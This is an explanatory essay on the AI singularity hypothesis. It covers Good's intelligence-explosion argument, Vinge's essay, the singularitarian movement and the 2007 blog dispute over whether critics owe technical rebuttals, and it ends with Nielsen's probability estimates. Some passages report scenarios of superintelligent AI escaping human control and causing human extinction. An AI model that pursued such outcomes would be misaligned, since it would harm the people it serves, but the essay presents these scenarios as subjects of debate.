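# Must critics of the AI singularity answer its technical arguments? The dispute over what counts as a serious objection

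## The singularity hypothesis and the people who argue about it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become better than people at designing machines, after which progress becomes too fast for people to follow or steer. Statisticians and science fiction writers developed the idea between the 1960s and the 1990s. A small movement formed around it at the turn of the century, and its ideas later reached the founders and funders of leading AI companies.

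The singularity hypothesis has had critics from the start, and much of the dispute is about the criticism itself. People who expect a singularity complain that critics mock them, psychoanalyse them or lecture them on politics without saying whether the prediction is false. Many critics answer that no one is obliged to give a technical rebuttal to an idea that does not yet have the standing of a technical field.

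The singularity hypothesis is the claim that AI which improves AI will soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The hypothesis combines a claim about mechanism (machines improving machines) with a claim about timing (soon), and a person can accept either without the other.

### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The mechanism comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.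 The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's first step is a definition and his second is hard to deny, so his argument depends mainly on the claim that an explosion would follow. A machine might design a slightly better machine, which designs a very slightly better one, and the process could peter out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who did more than anyone to organise the movement, stated the missing condition in 2007. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* reproduces the passage. Each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission does in a critical mass of uranium. Good's passage does not establish that condition, and later critics have expressed it in growth equations and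 disputed it in that form. His argument also gives no reason to think anyone will build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good simply judged it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century. None was, which counts against his forecast but not against his argument about what would follow if one were built.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, attached the word "singularity" to the argument. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes an early use from his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, where he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. Ten years later he made the full case at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) names four routes to an intelligence greater than ours: a computer that "wakes up", a large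 network that does so together with its users, an interface so close that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge based the timing on the steady growth of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that ran such experiments at much higher speed would open a similar gap between itself and us, perhaps within a month or two, or even a day or two. Vinge thought Good had described the runaway process but passed over its most disturbing consequence. Such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and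 the physical extinction of the human race was one possible outcome. He also argued that laws against building it would only ensure that somebody else built it first.

Vinge also described how he might turn out to be wrong. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, both of whom had argued against thinking machines, and he reported on a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers already stood within a factor of a thousand of it, while another suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If those last were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it, and nothing would ever wake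 up. He returned to the possibility in 2007 with a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists under the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

### How fast, and how sure

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The difference matters because a slow takeoff leaves time to notice mistakes, pass laws and shut things down. People who agree that superintelligence is coming still disagree about how fast takeoff will be. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* argues that the energy cost of computing will stretch takeoff over years. A reader asked in reply whether an explosion that takes a week instead of a day should count as an "intelligence gust of warm wind", and objected that the physical limits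 are far too loose to settle anything.

In his 2007 passage, Yudkowsky sorted believers into schools that people still confuse. The strong form of "accelerating change", the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the claim that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict roughly when AI will arrive. Vinge's "event horizon" is the claim that nobody can predict what comes after a smarter-than-human mind, because doing so would require being that smart. The "intelligence explosion" of Good and Yudkowsky is the feedback argument, which does not depend on smooth curves. Showing that Kurzweil's curves are badly drawn therefore does little to refute Good.

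Such claims can be judged from the inside view or the outside view. The inside view judges a claim by the detailed argument for it, while the outside view judges it by the record of similar claims, or of the people who make them. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen by Christmas. To take the inside view, the householder can go through the plan and find that the plumber needs two days, the plaster needs a week to dry, the cabinets come on the first of December, and nothing seems to stand in the way. To take the outside view, the householder can call the builder's last ten customers and learn that seven of their kitchens ran late. After doing both, the householder might put the chance of a kitchen by Christmas at 0.4. That number is a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability between 0 and 1.

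Credences change with evidence. Suppose a householder has a credence of 0.4 that a job will finish on schedule, and then the cabinets arrive on time. This happens in 90% of jobs that finish on schedule and in 60% of jobs that do not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, raises the credence to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5. If the householder had started at exactly 0, no evidence would have changed the credence. Good was a Bayesian and, according to Gizmodo, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could still learn from new evidence.

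Vinge's essay already contains both an inside-view and an outside-view argument. The first is the hardware trend. The second came from the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge gave definite dates in response.

### The singularitarians

A singularitarian, in the broad sense, is someone who thinks the singularity is likely and worth acting on. Mark Plus coined the word in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. He was one of the Extropians, a circle of the 1990s who hoped that technology would remove the limits on human life. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the group's mailing list included Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson.

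The Extropians had some interest in criticism. Hanson complained in 1998 that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one point. As he relates in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and a two-week open discussion on the list followed.

Seven months later Yudkowsky set up a forum with the opposite purpose. The announcement, *LIST* (1999), described people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible and needed somewhere to trade advice, money and business plans. The forum's rules excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future is desirable in principle, and sent anyone who wanted to argue about them back to the Extropians. Yudkowsky thought the movement had more brains than money, and was willing to relax the entry standards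 for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest.

Yudkowsky also changed the meaning of "singularitarian". The Alignment Forum quotes his recollection that he asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word and received it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) then reserved it for activists who work to make a singularity more likely, which excluded people who merely thought one probable. He insisted that the singularity was a natural event with technological causes, and asked anyone who identified it with a religious apocalypse to keep the two vocabularies separate. When a correspondent joked that believers should call themselves "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky replied that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over other singularitarians.

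Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and the future of humanity, to February 2000. It dates the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, by Yudkowsky with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to July of that year. The institute set out to speed up AI, but within months Yudkowsky began to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent. He turned to what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals reliably include human welfare. One participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, places that interest earlier, at about the start of SL4. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had produced up to 2002 obsolete, so a critic who quotes the *Principles* against him is quoting views he has disowned. By May 2004 Michael Anissimov was the institute's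 advocacy director, according to the newsletter *The SIAI Voice* (2004).

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) then brought the word to a much larger public. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* describes how the word's meaning loosened. Kurzweil titled a chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" and used the term for his own vision of technology improving the world, while other writers applied it to anyone who predicts a singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps in jest, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". Critics adopted the looser meaning, and the self-description became a label for other people. In 2013 the institute dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

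By then its ideas had reached the industry. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) dates the founding of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to September 2010 and lists Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Elon Musk and the programmer Jaan Tallinn among its early investors. Thiel had also funded the institute's annual Singularity Summit. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, says that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder and that Sam Altman called him critical in the decision to start OpenAI. People sometimes exaggerate these links. A correction in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, apparently from Tallinn, says that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. The record shows acquaintance, money and encouragement, but it cannot show how far the companies' present plans depend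 on the argument.

### Proponents and critics

A proponent is anyone who argues that rapid takeoff is likely enough to act on, whether they hope for it or fear it. Many have felt both hope and fear. Good opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, then made a good outcome conditional on the machine being docile. The *Principles* offer every human being the prospect of endless growth, but concede a paragraph later that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of us and might break us up for our atoms. Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. In a statement of its aims, the Singularity Institute declined to predict either outcome and said it did not know when the explosion would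 come.

The camps' positions have since diverged. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and their institute wants an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Accelerationists, by contrast, want development to go faster, though not all of them expect an intelligence explosion. Fortune (2023) counts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among them because of his "techno-optimist manifesto", which attacks sceptics of big technology companies.

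Critics, the people who reject the hypothesis, its urgency or the way its supporters argue for it, have even less in common. Penrose denies that computation can reproduce human understanding. Searle argues that running a program does not amount to understanding, so on his view a machine could outperform every human scientist and still understand nothing. Gordon Moore, the engineer whose law about computer chips underlies many singularity forecasts, said in 2008 that the singularity would never occur. The science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, finds belief in the singularity preposterous and compares it to a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus. Some social scientists regard today's language models as a social technology, more like a market or a library than a developing mind,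 and hold that the real singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Humanists such as the rhetorician Dale Carrico study talk about superintelligence as culture and politics.

Many of these objections predate recent advances in AI. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. Models have improved considerably since then, and by late 2026 they work as agents that carry out long programming tasks with little help. AI also does a growing share of AI research. At the companies that build the leading models, it writes much of the code, while human engineers direct and review the work. The claim that machines cannot contribute to designing machines is therefore no longer tenable. It is still unclear whether each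 improvement will lead to another of equal size, and how quickly.

Moore's denial concerns the technical question of what can be built, by whom, how fast and with what probability. Carrico asks why people believe in superintelligence and whom the belief serves. Horgan's comparison with the resurrection conveys his verdict but makes no argument about machines. Many proponents would say that only technical objections deserve an answer, and would want a credence attached to them. Many critics regard that rule as a way of winning before the discussion starts.

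## The 2007 exchange in which the demand was made and refused

In September and October 2007, a few people argued on Dale Carrico's blog, Amor Mundi, about whether a critic of the singularity has to discuss its technical side. Carrico had trained in analytic philosophy before taking a doctorate in rhetoric. His main opponents were Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute, a young newcomer to the movement named Nick Tarleton, and an anonymous graduate student who posted as "Utilitarian". A former enthusiast who signed as jimf took Carrico's side. The threads are long and often rude, but the participants answered one another, and both sides gave ground.

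### What Carrico meant by "superlative"

Anissimov had recommended a short text that sorted attitudes to technology into four: that it will turn out extremely well, extremely badly, neutrally, or extremely in one direction or the other. Carrico (2007) rejected all four in *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)*. He objected that each treats technology as a single thing with a direction of its own, whereas people research, fund, test, regulate and find uses for it.

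Anissimov also wrongly supposed that Carrico used "superlative" to mean sweeping change and did not believe in such change. Carrico did, but thought the point too obvious to count as an insight. He called talk about technology superlative when it dwells on an idealised distant future at the expense of present problems, when it gives technology the kind of meaning people once found in religion, and when it invites people to identify with one particular future instead of deliberating about it.

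Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema*, matched three promises of the futurists with three traditional attributes of God: superintelligence with omniscience, greatly extended powers and lifespans with omnipotence, and superabundance with perfect goodness. He also matched each promise with an everyday counterpart, such as tested knowledge, public healthcare or public investment. He thought these promises drew their plausibility from the everyday counterparts and their excitement from the divine attributes.

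A sympathetic commenter on the September thread gave the example of some enthusiasts who said nobody need worry about water, because nanotechnology would let people pave the deserts with solar panels and use the power to desalinate the sea. The commenter objected that access to water is a political and economic problem, and that the scheme would fail its first environmental review. Someone else answered that political problems can have technical solutions, so one has to look at each case.

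Carrico criticised the talk itself because he thought it was what had effects. In his view, no small group could steer technological change towards the future it wanted, because the process is too complicated and involves too many other people. But a small group could supply metaphors and assumptions that affect current argument and policy. Carrico (2007), in *Still More on Superlativity*, called this influence almost always terrible. He thought it replaced complicated problems with simple ones, encouraged consumption through hype and militarism through fear, and promoted contempt for ordinary people's ability to decide things that affect them.

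Carrico estimated that the movement had never attracted more than a few thousand people, which is in some tension with how much trouble he took over it. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, Carrico (2007) gave two reasons for the attention. The movement had a disproportionate voice in public discussion, and it displayed in pure form attitudes that were common, in diluted form, among powerful people. He compared studying it to reading Ayn Rand to understand market economics as governments practise it. The second reason would hold even if nobody listened to singularitarians. The first is a claim about influence, which he illustrated in these threads but did not measure.

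Anissimov pressed Carrico on molecular manufacturing, the proposal to build objects molecule by molecule with tiny machines, arguing that one either accepts that it is possible or does not. Carrico granted that it was logically possible and asked, "So what?" Countless other outcomes were also logically possible, he said, and seemed to him at least as likely. When a commenter asked him to stop mocking such ideas and address the arguments, he answered that ridicule is an appropriate response to the ridiculous.

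An anonymous commenter then made the demand most plainly, asking Carrico for a substantive criticism of the singularity, meaning one about the world rather than about people who hold beliefs about it. The commenter said it was not enough to show that singularitarianism is dangerous if its claims are false, because everyone already knew that, and wanted to know why the claims are false. The commenter added that the two sides might have to agree to disagree about what an "argument" is.

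### Tarleton's argument

Tarleton had suggested that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) or molecular nanotechnology could let a small group transform the world without much help from wider social forces. On 28 September Carrico agreed that sudden shifts of power caused by technology matter a great deal, and expected malicious software to cause some. But he denied that debating whether remote inventions are feasible helps anyone discuss such shifts sensibly.

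Tarleton's reply, in the comments, contains an argument that proponents have used in one version or another ever since. It can be put in three premises:

1. How urgent superintelligence is depends on how likely it is to arrive in the next few decades, and on how much it would change if it did.
2. Those are largely technical questions.
3. Someone who treats superintelligence as not very urgent has therefore given an answer to the technical questions, even while declining to discuss them.

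If the premises hold, attacking the rhetoric or psychology of singularitarians does not answer the main question. Tarleton conceded that Carrico's critique rightly belonged at a different level, and that singularitarians who dismiss social factors altogether are shortsighted. He thought the rule that religious-sounding ideas are bunk generally works well, and had once applied it to singularitarianism himself, but he wrote that "reality is under no obligation to always conform to it". He also accepted that talk of imminent upheaval might discourage democratic deliberation, which was one of Carrico's chief complaints.

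Tarleton's second argument in the same comment gets less attention but may be better than the first. He said that how much attention a technology's motives and institutions deserve depends on the resources needed to build it. If it takes a state or a huge corporation, their politics will largely determine what happens. If a few skilled people can build it with modest resources, somebody probably will, whatever the rest of society prefers. Carrico's preference for politics over engineering therefore depended on an engineering estimate of what the technology would take to build.

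Tarleton estimated that small groups were probably not far from being able to do it. By late October Carrico had argued the opposite. He wrote that the authorities would shut down any Singularity Institute project that came close, and that otherwise only corporations and the military would have the resources. Carrico has proved closer to right on this point, since the leading AI systems of 2026 come from a few very rich companies. By Tarleton's own rule, that makes the politics of those companies more important. It also means that a technical fact strengthened Carrico's case, which is roughly what Tarleton had said about such cases.

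The third premise is questionable because how much effort a danger deserves depends on how much the effort would help, as well as on the danger's probability and size. Suppose one person thinks the probability that superintelligence will bring disaster within thirty years is 0.1, and that a certain programme of work would remove a thousandth of that risk. Another thinks the probability is 0.001, and that the same work would remove a tenth of the risk. Both expect the work to lower the chance of disaster by 0.0001, so they should give it the same priority, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred.

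So a critic's failure to act on superintelligence doesn't show how likely they think it is. Later in the thread, jimf told Utilitarian that it was unhealthy to expect to have any effect on the probability of human extinction. That is an opinion about how much effort helps, and a person could hold it while thinking extinction quite likely. Utilitarian compared the matter to voting, where a tiny chance of deciding the result can still be worth something. Tarleton's premise does apply to a critic who says superintelligence is not urgent because it is a fantasy. Carrico said things very close to that, and later in October 2007 he stated one of them as a probability.

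The first of two replies to Tarleton came from jimf, who accused him of taking for granted that artificial general intelligence and molecular nanotechnology had been shown to be plausible to "the intellectual world at large". They had not been in 2007, but Tarleton had claimed only a nontrivial probability, which needs much less support than a demonstration. Taking the outside view, jimf could fairly have inferred from outsiders' scepticism that the probability was low, and that would have been a respectable answer to Tarleton's question.

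Carrico agreed with jimf and compared the debate about superintelligence to monks debating how many angels can stand on a pinhead. The debate may feel thoroughly technical to the monks, and some may argue brilliantly, but none of this is evidence that angels exist. The comparison is fair in that skill and rigour in a discussion do not show that its subject is real. But an outsider who wants to know whether superintelligence is like the angels has to examine what people say about superintelligence. Utilitarian made this point a few days later, granting that singularitarians resembled religious believers in some of their motives but adding that "analysis of substance seems unavoidable".

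### The nuclear weapons question

Utilitarian then tried to find out what would count as a good enough reason to start thinking about a dangerous technology. Utilitarian asked when public discussion of nuclear weapons would first have been useful, and which developments in physics and politics made it so, then asked the same about biological weapons. On climate change, Utilitarian asked whether it would have been better if private individuals had paid for more measurement before the science was settled, in order to settle it.

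Carrico did not reply, but jimf suggested 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. He said the case differed from AI because a fission weapon was by then "a well-established technical possibility".

Utilitarian doubted that a bomb was already known to be possible at the date jimf chose, citing the huge unsolved engineering problems that faced the Manhattan Project. The history supports this doubt. Einstein's letter described a bomb as conceivable but much less certain than a chain reaction, and nobody produced a controlled chain reaction until December 1942. People were therefore acting on a possibility that nobody had yet established. Utilitarian conceded that the comparison was lopsided. Chain reactions showed that nuclear energy could be released, and human brains show that intelligence can exist, but physicists were far fewer engineering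 steps from a bomb than programmers were from a thinking machine.

Utilitarian argued that additional uncertain steps should lower the priority of a danger in proportion, but not to nothing. If 90% of new HIV drugs fail in trials, a company should pay at most a tenth as much for an untested drug as for one certain to succeed, but it should still pay something. Some preparations also take a long time. Theories of deterrence, rules for securing warheads and the hotline between Washington and Moscow could all have been worked out before there were any nuclear bombs, and might have made the early Cold War safer.

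The 1939 example also raises a problem for proponents, because the letter Einstein signed helped to start the American bomb programme. jimf quoted Einstein's later statement that he regretted signing it and would not have done so had he known that the fear of a German bomb was unfounded. Utilitarian accepted that people should keep quiet about a dangerous technology if public discussion speeds it up more than it improves precautions. Whether that condition holds for AI deserves more attention than it got in the thread, since people worried about superintelligence went on to encourage and fund some of the companies now building advanced AI.

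Utilitarian also asked which advances in AI would justify serious work on timelines and safety. The suggested candidates included software that translated better than nine in ten human translators, computer vision that beat people at recognising objects, readable proofs of major open problems in mathematics, and a system that could manage a patient's whole treatment, including surgery. The last candidate was a theory of intelligence so robust that most computer scientists expected human-level machines within five years. Utilitarian later explained that this one was a trap, because anyone who waited for it would have left no time for slow preparations.

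jimf's answer to most of the list was that those would be "pretty interesting developments". He did not say whether any of them would change his mind about the effort. AI systems have since passed the tests on object recognition and mathematical proof, and a reader who wants to know whether this should have moved the critics of 2007 finds nothing in the thread to go by. It was a missed chance. Naming a milestone would have committed jimf to no probability at all, and would have shown that his scepticism depended on evidence.

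When a commenter named Steven asked for the best technical criticism, jimf was more definite. He pointed to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had argued since the 1960s that intelligence cannot be reduced to explicit facts and rules. He predicted that AI built by manipulating symbols in that way would never happen, though he found simulating a brain less implausible. The forecast has held up fairly well, because today's language models learn from data instead of having their knowledge written in by hand. But it applied to only one method of building AI.

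The thread ends with a comment from a physicist who had spent some years in technical debates with proponents of nanotechnology. The physicist had come to think that Carrico's cultural approach was perhaps more valuable, because arguments that look technical often stand in for deep ideological disagreements.

### "A fat zero"

Five days later, under a post that contained only a link, Utilitarian listed ten points on which the two sides agreed or differed. In *The Superlative Summary*, Carrico (2007) had not asked for such a list, but called the conversation welcome. Utilitarian agreed with him that literal immortality and an economy without scarcity were radically unlikely, that some AI entrepreneurs had been making extreme and mistaken claims for years, and that transhumanists (people who want technology to transform human nature) gave too little weight to mainstream scepticism. Utilitarian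 also thought that ordinary research institutions would do most of the work and that transhumanists underrated them.

In point seven, Utilitarian took Carrico to assign a lower probability to superintelligence within 25, 50 or 1,000 years, though how much lower was unclear. Utilitarian's own estimates already allowed for AI's poor record and the divided opinion of computer scientists, and Utilitarian would not revise them further because of Carrico's disbelief "without new particular arguments". This is a reasonable way to treat a dissenter, but it gives no weight to disbelief without such arguments, and Carrico had explained at length why he would not offer them.

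jimf objected to the fanaticism he saw in talk of "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) when it rested on "extremely, extremely dubious" projections. He cited Bertrand Russell's advice to act only on what is probably true if being wrong would be disastrous. Utilitarian replied that the rule would forbid most political activity, since the chance that one person changes a policy is nearer to 0.00001 than to 0.51, and would forbid a good deal of cancer research too. Then came the request: what did "extremely, extremely" correspond to as a number, and which projections did jimf mean? The purpose was to separate disagreements about technology from disagreements about values.

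jimf first asked what a number could offer "except to provide a false sense of precision and certainty". Then he answered the other half of the question. He remembered a post from 2004 on the SL4 mailing list, in which someone in Singularity Institute circles blamed himself for having almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to write an AI. Nobody on the list had seemed surprised. jimf concluded that these people thought a lone amateur might produce an AI by accident over the holidays, and he called the probability of that "a fat zero".

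Utilitarian agreed at once that the chance of this was close to zero. Utilitarian took more seriously the idea that a well-staffed non-profit project might be possible, or that published research on the dangers might make later corporate and military projects more careful.

The exchange about the number cleared up a misunderstanding, mostly because jimf said which projection he had in mind. Until then, both sides had been arguing about "AI" while thinking of different events. If he had given only the figure, Utilitarian would have taken it to apply to machine intelligence in general, and the two would have kept disagreeing about a claim that neither of them held.

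His first answer deserves a hearing as well. A number attached to a vague claim can make a hunch look like a measurement. But the remedy for false precision is a range or a rough bound, such as "less than one in a thousand", and Utilitarian would evidently have accepted one. Taken literally, zero is also the most precise credence there is, and one that no evidence can raise. jimf was probably exaggerating for effect, as people do. If so, his two answers are compatible, and neither tells anyone what he thought of the more serious projections. (The physicist Michael Nielsen later tried to turn the demand for a number into a calculation.)

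### Carrico's grounds for refusing

Carrico joined the October thread late and addressed several of the ten points. He did not object to democratic deliberation about risks, including existential ones, but he disliked how closely talk of such risks resembled the language of the war on terror. On point seven, he refused to discuss whether superintelligence was feasible, or when it might come, until its advocates persuaded him that they knew what the word "intelligent" means.

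A few paragraphs later he gave an estimate anyway. Utilitarian had compared two routes to advanced AI, evolution from computer viruses and deliberate construction by people, and found the second far more plausible. Carrico wrote that both were "sufficiently close to zero probability" that nobody need compare them. But if "intelligent" is too ill-defined for anyone to estimate when an intelligent machine will arrive, it is also too ill-defined for anyone to say that the chance is near zero. If the word is clear enough to support that estimate, one may ask what the estimate rests on. This is the case that Tarleton's third premise describes.

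The complaint about definitions has force of its own, however. At the end of October, Carrico asked Anissimov what kind of "smarter" he meant, how many dimensions intelligence has, how they relate to each other, and how having a body enables and limits them. A proponent can avoid some of these questions by talking about tasks, as Good did when he defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it could do better than people. Forecasting whether machines will write better software than programmers requires no theory of intelligence. But the argument for a rapid takeoff also depends on machines continuing to get better at designing machines as they apply that skill to themselves, and on those gains carrying over to science, strategy and persuasion. Carrico was asking whether there is a single quantity called intelligence that behaves this way. That is a technical objection, and he could have pressed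 it as one.

Carrico's second reason for refusing was that the field had no technical standing. In late October he mockingly told singularitarians that they were not "ready for prime time critique", since most of their work was not science by the standards he knew from teaching the history and philosophy of science. His third reason was that technical debate, whatever its quality, moves attention from the present to an imagined future. He had said on 28 September that the demand for technical debate always did this, just as he was trying to discuss effects on policy and public argument.

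The third ground is a good reason for Carrico to spend his own time elsewhere, but it is harder to defend as a reason for everyone to do so, because attention to a distant danger is a distraction only if the danger is unlikely or nothing useful can be done about it yet. An anonymous commenter on *A Superlative Schema* gave the example of a charity that must choose between saving five-year-olds and saving fifty-year-olds. If there is a substantial chance that medicine will one day give the children, but not the adults, lives of a thousand years, the charity has a reason to favour the children. Present choices depend on models of the future, even for people who would rather not discuss it. Carrico conceded this, writing "Yes, models, yes, imagination, yes, foresight", and asked that such models show many possible futures and respect the diversity of the people who will live in them.

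Carrico's complaint about political effects, by contrast, does not depend on a forecast. Fear of a superintelligent machine could distort budgets or flatter technical elites even if such a machine were certain to arrive, just as a real military threat can serve as a pretext. Carrico wrote that his critique was "not finally a critique about technology". If so, he doesn't need to estimate how likely superintelligence is until he uses the critique to conclude that people should not work on it.

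In late October, Carrico stated his position more carefully. A blogger named Roko had compared transhumanists to a lookout in a crow's nest, who might well be wrong about what he sees but should still be taken seriously. Carrico responded with a parody in which a Professor Zed is preparing to release "goofog" from a jungle laboratory, and a billion people may die. The parody's argument is that this is probably nonsense, but even a 5% chance of its being true would justify giving a billion dollars to an institute for stamping out goofog, and if that fails to persuade, the author can always raise the number of deaths.

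The parody rightly shows that the multiplication alone proves nothing, since anyone can get an alarming product by multiplying an invented probability by an enormous loss. But it works as a joke because everybody knows that the chance of goofog is nowhere near 5%, as there is no reason to believe in it. Whether superintelligence is in the same position depends on the reasons people offer for it. Carrico had shown that a probability needs support, and proponents could reply that "close to zero" needs support too.

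The next day Carrico backed away from that figure, or at least did not repeat it. He told Anissimov that he did not "utterly" discount the 5% risk that singularitarians liked to cite, although he thought they had made the number up, and that he did not claim to be certain their scenarios would never happen. He argued that people who work on malicious software, automated weapons and surveillance were better placed to deal with whatever part of the risk was real. This is the best version of his case. Unlike the claim that the whole subject is a fantasy, it can hold even if the risk is 5%, because it concerns who can usefully do what.

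### The restatement of 2009

Carrico returned to the argument in April 2009 and argued mainly that futurists lacked standing. In *Superlativity Exposed*, Carrico (2009) told futurists who wanted to debate timelines that they had "not earned the right" to a technical discussion. He said that since they claimed to respect science, they should look at the citation indexes, which count how often researchers cite a piece of work. Scientists outside the movement, he argued, did not take its leading figures seriously, at least on the claims at issue. A few days earlier he had written that people making extraordinary claims must convince sceptics in terms that sceptics accept, and that to argue with futurists on futurists' own terms "is actually to concede you ground".

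Citation counts are a legitimate outside view. A reader who can't check an argument is right to ask whether specialists have found it worth using, and Utilitarian had already agreed that transhumanists neglected this evidence. In October 2007 Utilitarian had offered to help pay for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, like those done for the UN's climate panel. A survey would have measured those opinions more directly than citations do, since researchers may ignore a question for many reasons besides thinking the answer is no.

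Standing also varies from person to person. In the 2007 thread, Utilitarian mentioned that Nick Bostrom had published in excellent mainstream journals. Carrico replied that he found Bostrom original and took him seriously, though he regretted the company Bostrom kept. If good publications earned a person a technical discussion, Bostrom had earned one, and anyone who wished to could answer his arguments about superintelligence.

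In August 2009 Anissimov declared that he embraced superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance as goals, and Carrico confronted him with a dilemma. If Anissimov only wanted better software, medicine and manufacturing, almost everyone wants those, and nobody has to join a movement to get them. If he wanted something at odds with the work that people in those fields were actually doing, he could not claim their scientific credibility. Either way, Carrico argued, using the grand words was a way to declare membership of a group and helped no one solve a real problem.

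The dilemma works well against a vague wish for superabundance but less well against the intelligence explosion, which fits neither half of it. Good's claim was a prediction about where the ordinary improvement of machines would lead once machines could take part in it. Two people can do the same conventional software research while one believes the prediction and the other thinks it absurd, and their disagreement is about a matter of fact.

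Carrico said in 2009 that he would accept evidence that met the standards of consensus science and was patiently laid out. He expected that once proponents had put their project in those terms, all that would remain was mainstream support for well-funded and well-regulated research. A refusal on these grounds lasts only as long as the evidence is missing. But his view that politics comes before technology, which he repeated that August, does not depend on whether the evidence is supplied.

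## Whether a critic owes a probability

In 2007 jimf doubted that putting a number on his scepticism would offer anything but false precision. The demand for a number has three parts: a critic should have a probability in mind, the critic should publish it, and the published figure should guide policy. A critic may owe one of these without the others. Most married people have some idea how likely they are to divorce within ten years, but nobody expects them to announce it, and no court would act on it.

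### Nielsen's calculation

Intelligent people had told the physicist Michael Nielsen with complete certainty that the singularity was rubbish. Others had told him just as certainly that it should be one of humanity's central concerns. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to work out which probabilities a reasonable person could hold. He took three events from Vinge's essay:

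- A: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: the world changes beyond recognition, and a "post-human era" begins.

On this account C cannot happen without B, and B cannot happen without A. The probability of C is therefore a product:

p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B)

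Here p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. Someone who gives each of the three steps a probability of 0.1 gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Someone who gives each step 0.9 gets 0.729, or nearly three in four. Their conclusions differ by a factor of 729, even though neither is certain about any step.

Nielsen gave the widest ranges he thought a reasonable person could defend, then narrower ones for a moderate person, without arguing for particular values.

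| | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| p(C), the product | 0.002 to 0.729 | 0.012 to 0.512 |

He concluded that even the most sceptical reasonable person should give the singularity about one chance in 500, and a moderate person between 1% and 50%. He found the one in 500 striking because only extreme views produced a figure that low, and even then the singularity was close to being a serious possibility.

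Nielsen based his limits on what psychologists know about overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He thought nobody in 2011 understood brains or computers well enough to put p(A) at 0.01, and he expected that even Penrose would call his own argument against thinking machines speculative. He rejected 0.99 on the same grounds, since there might be an unknown obstacle, or civilisation might suffer a major setback, as most civilisations have within a few centuries.

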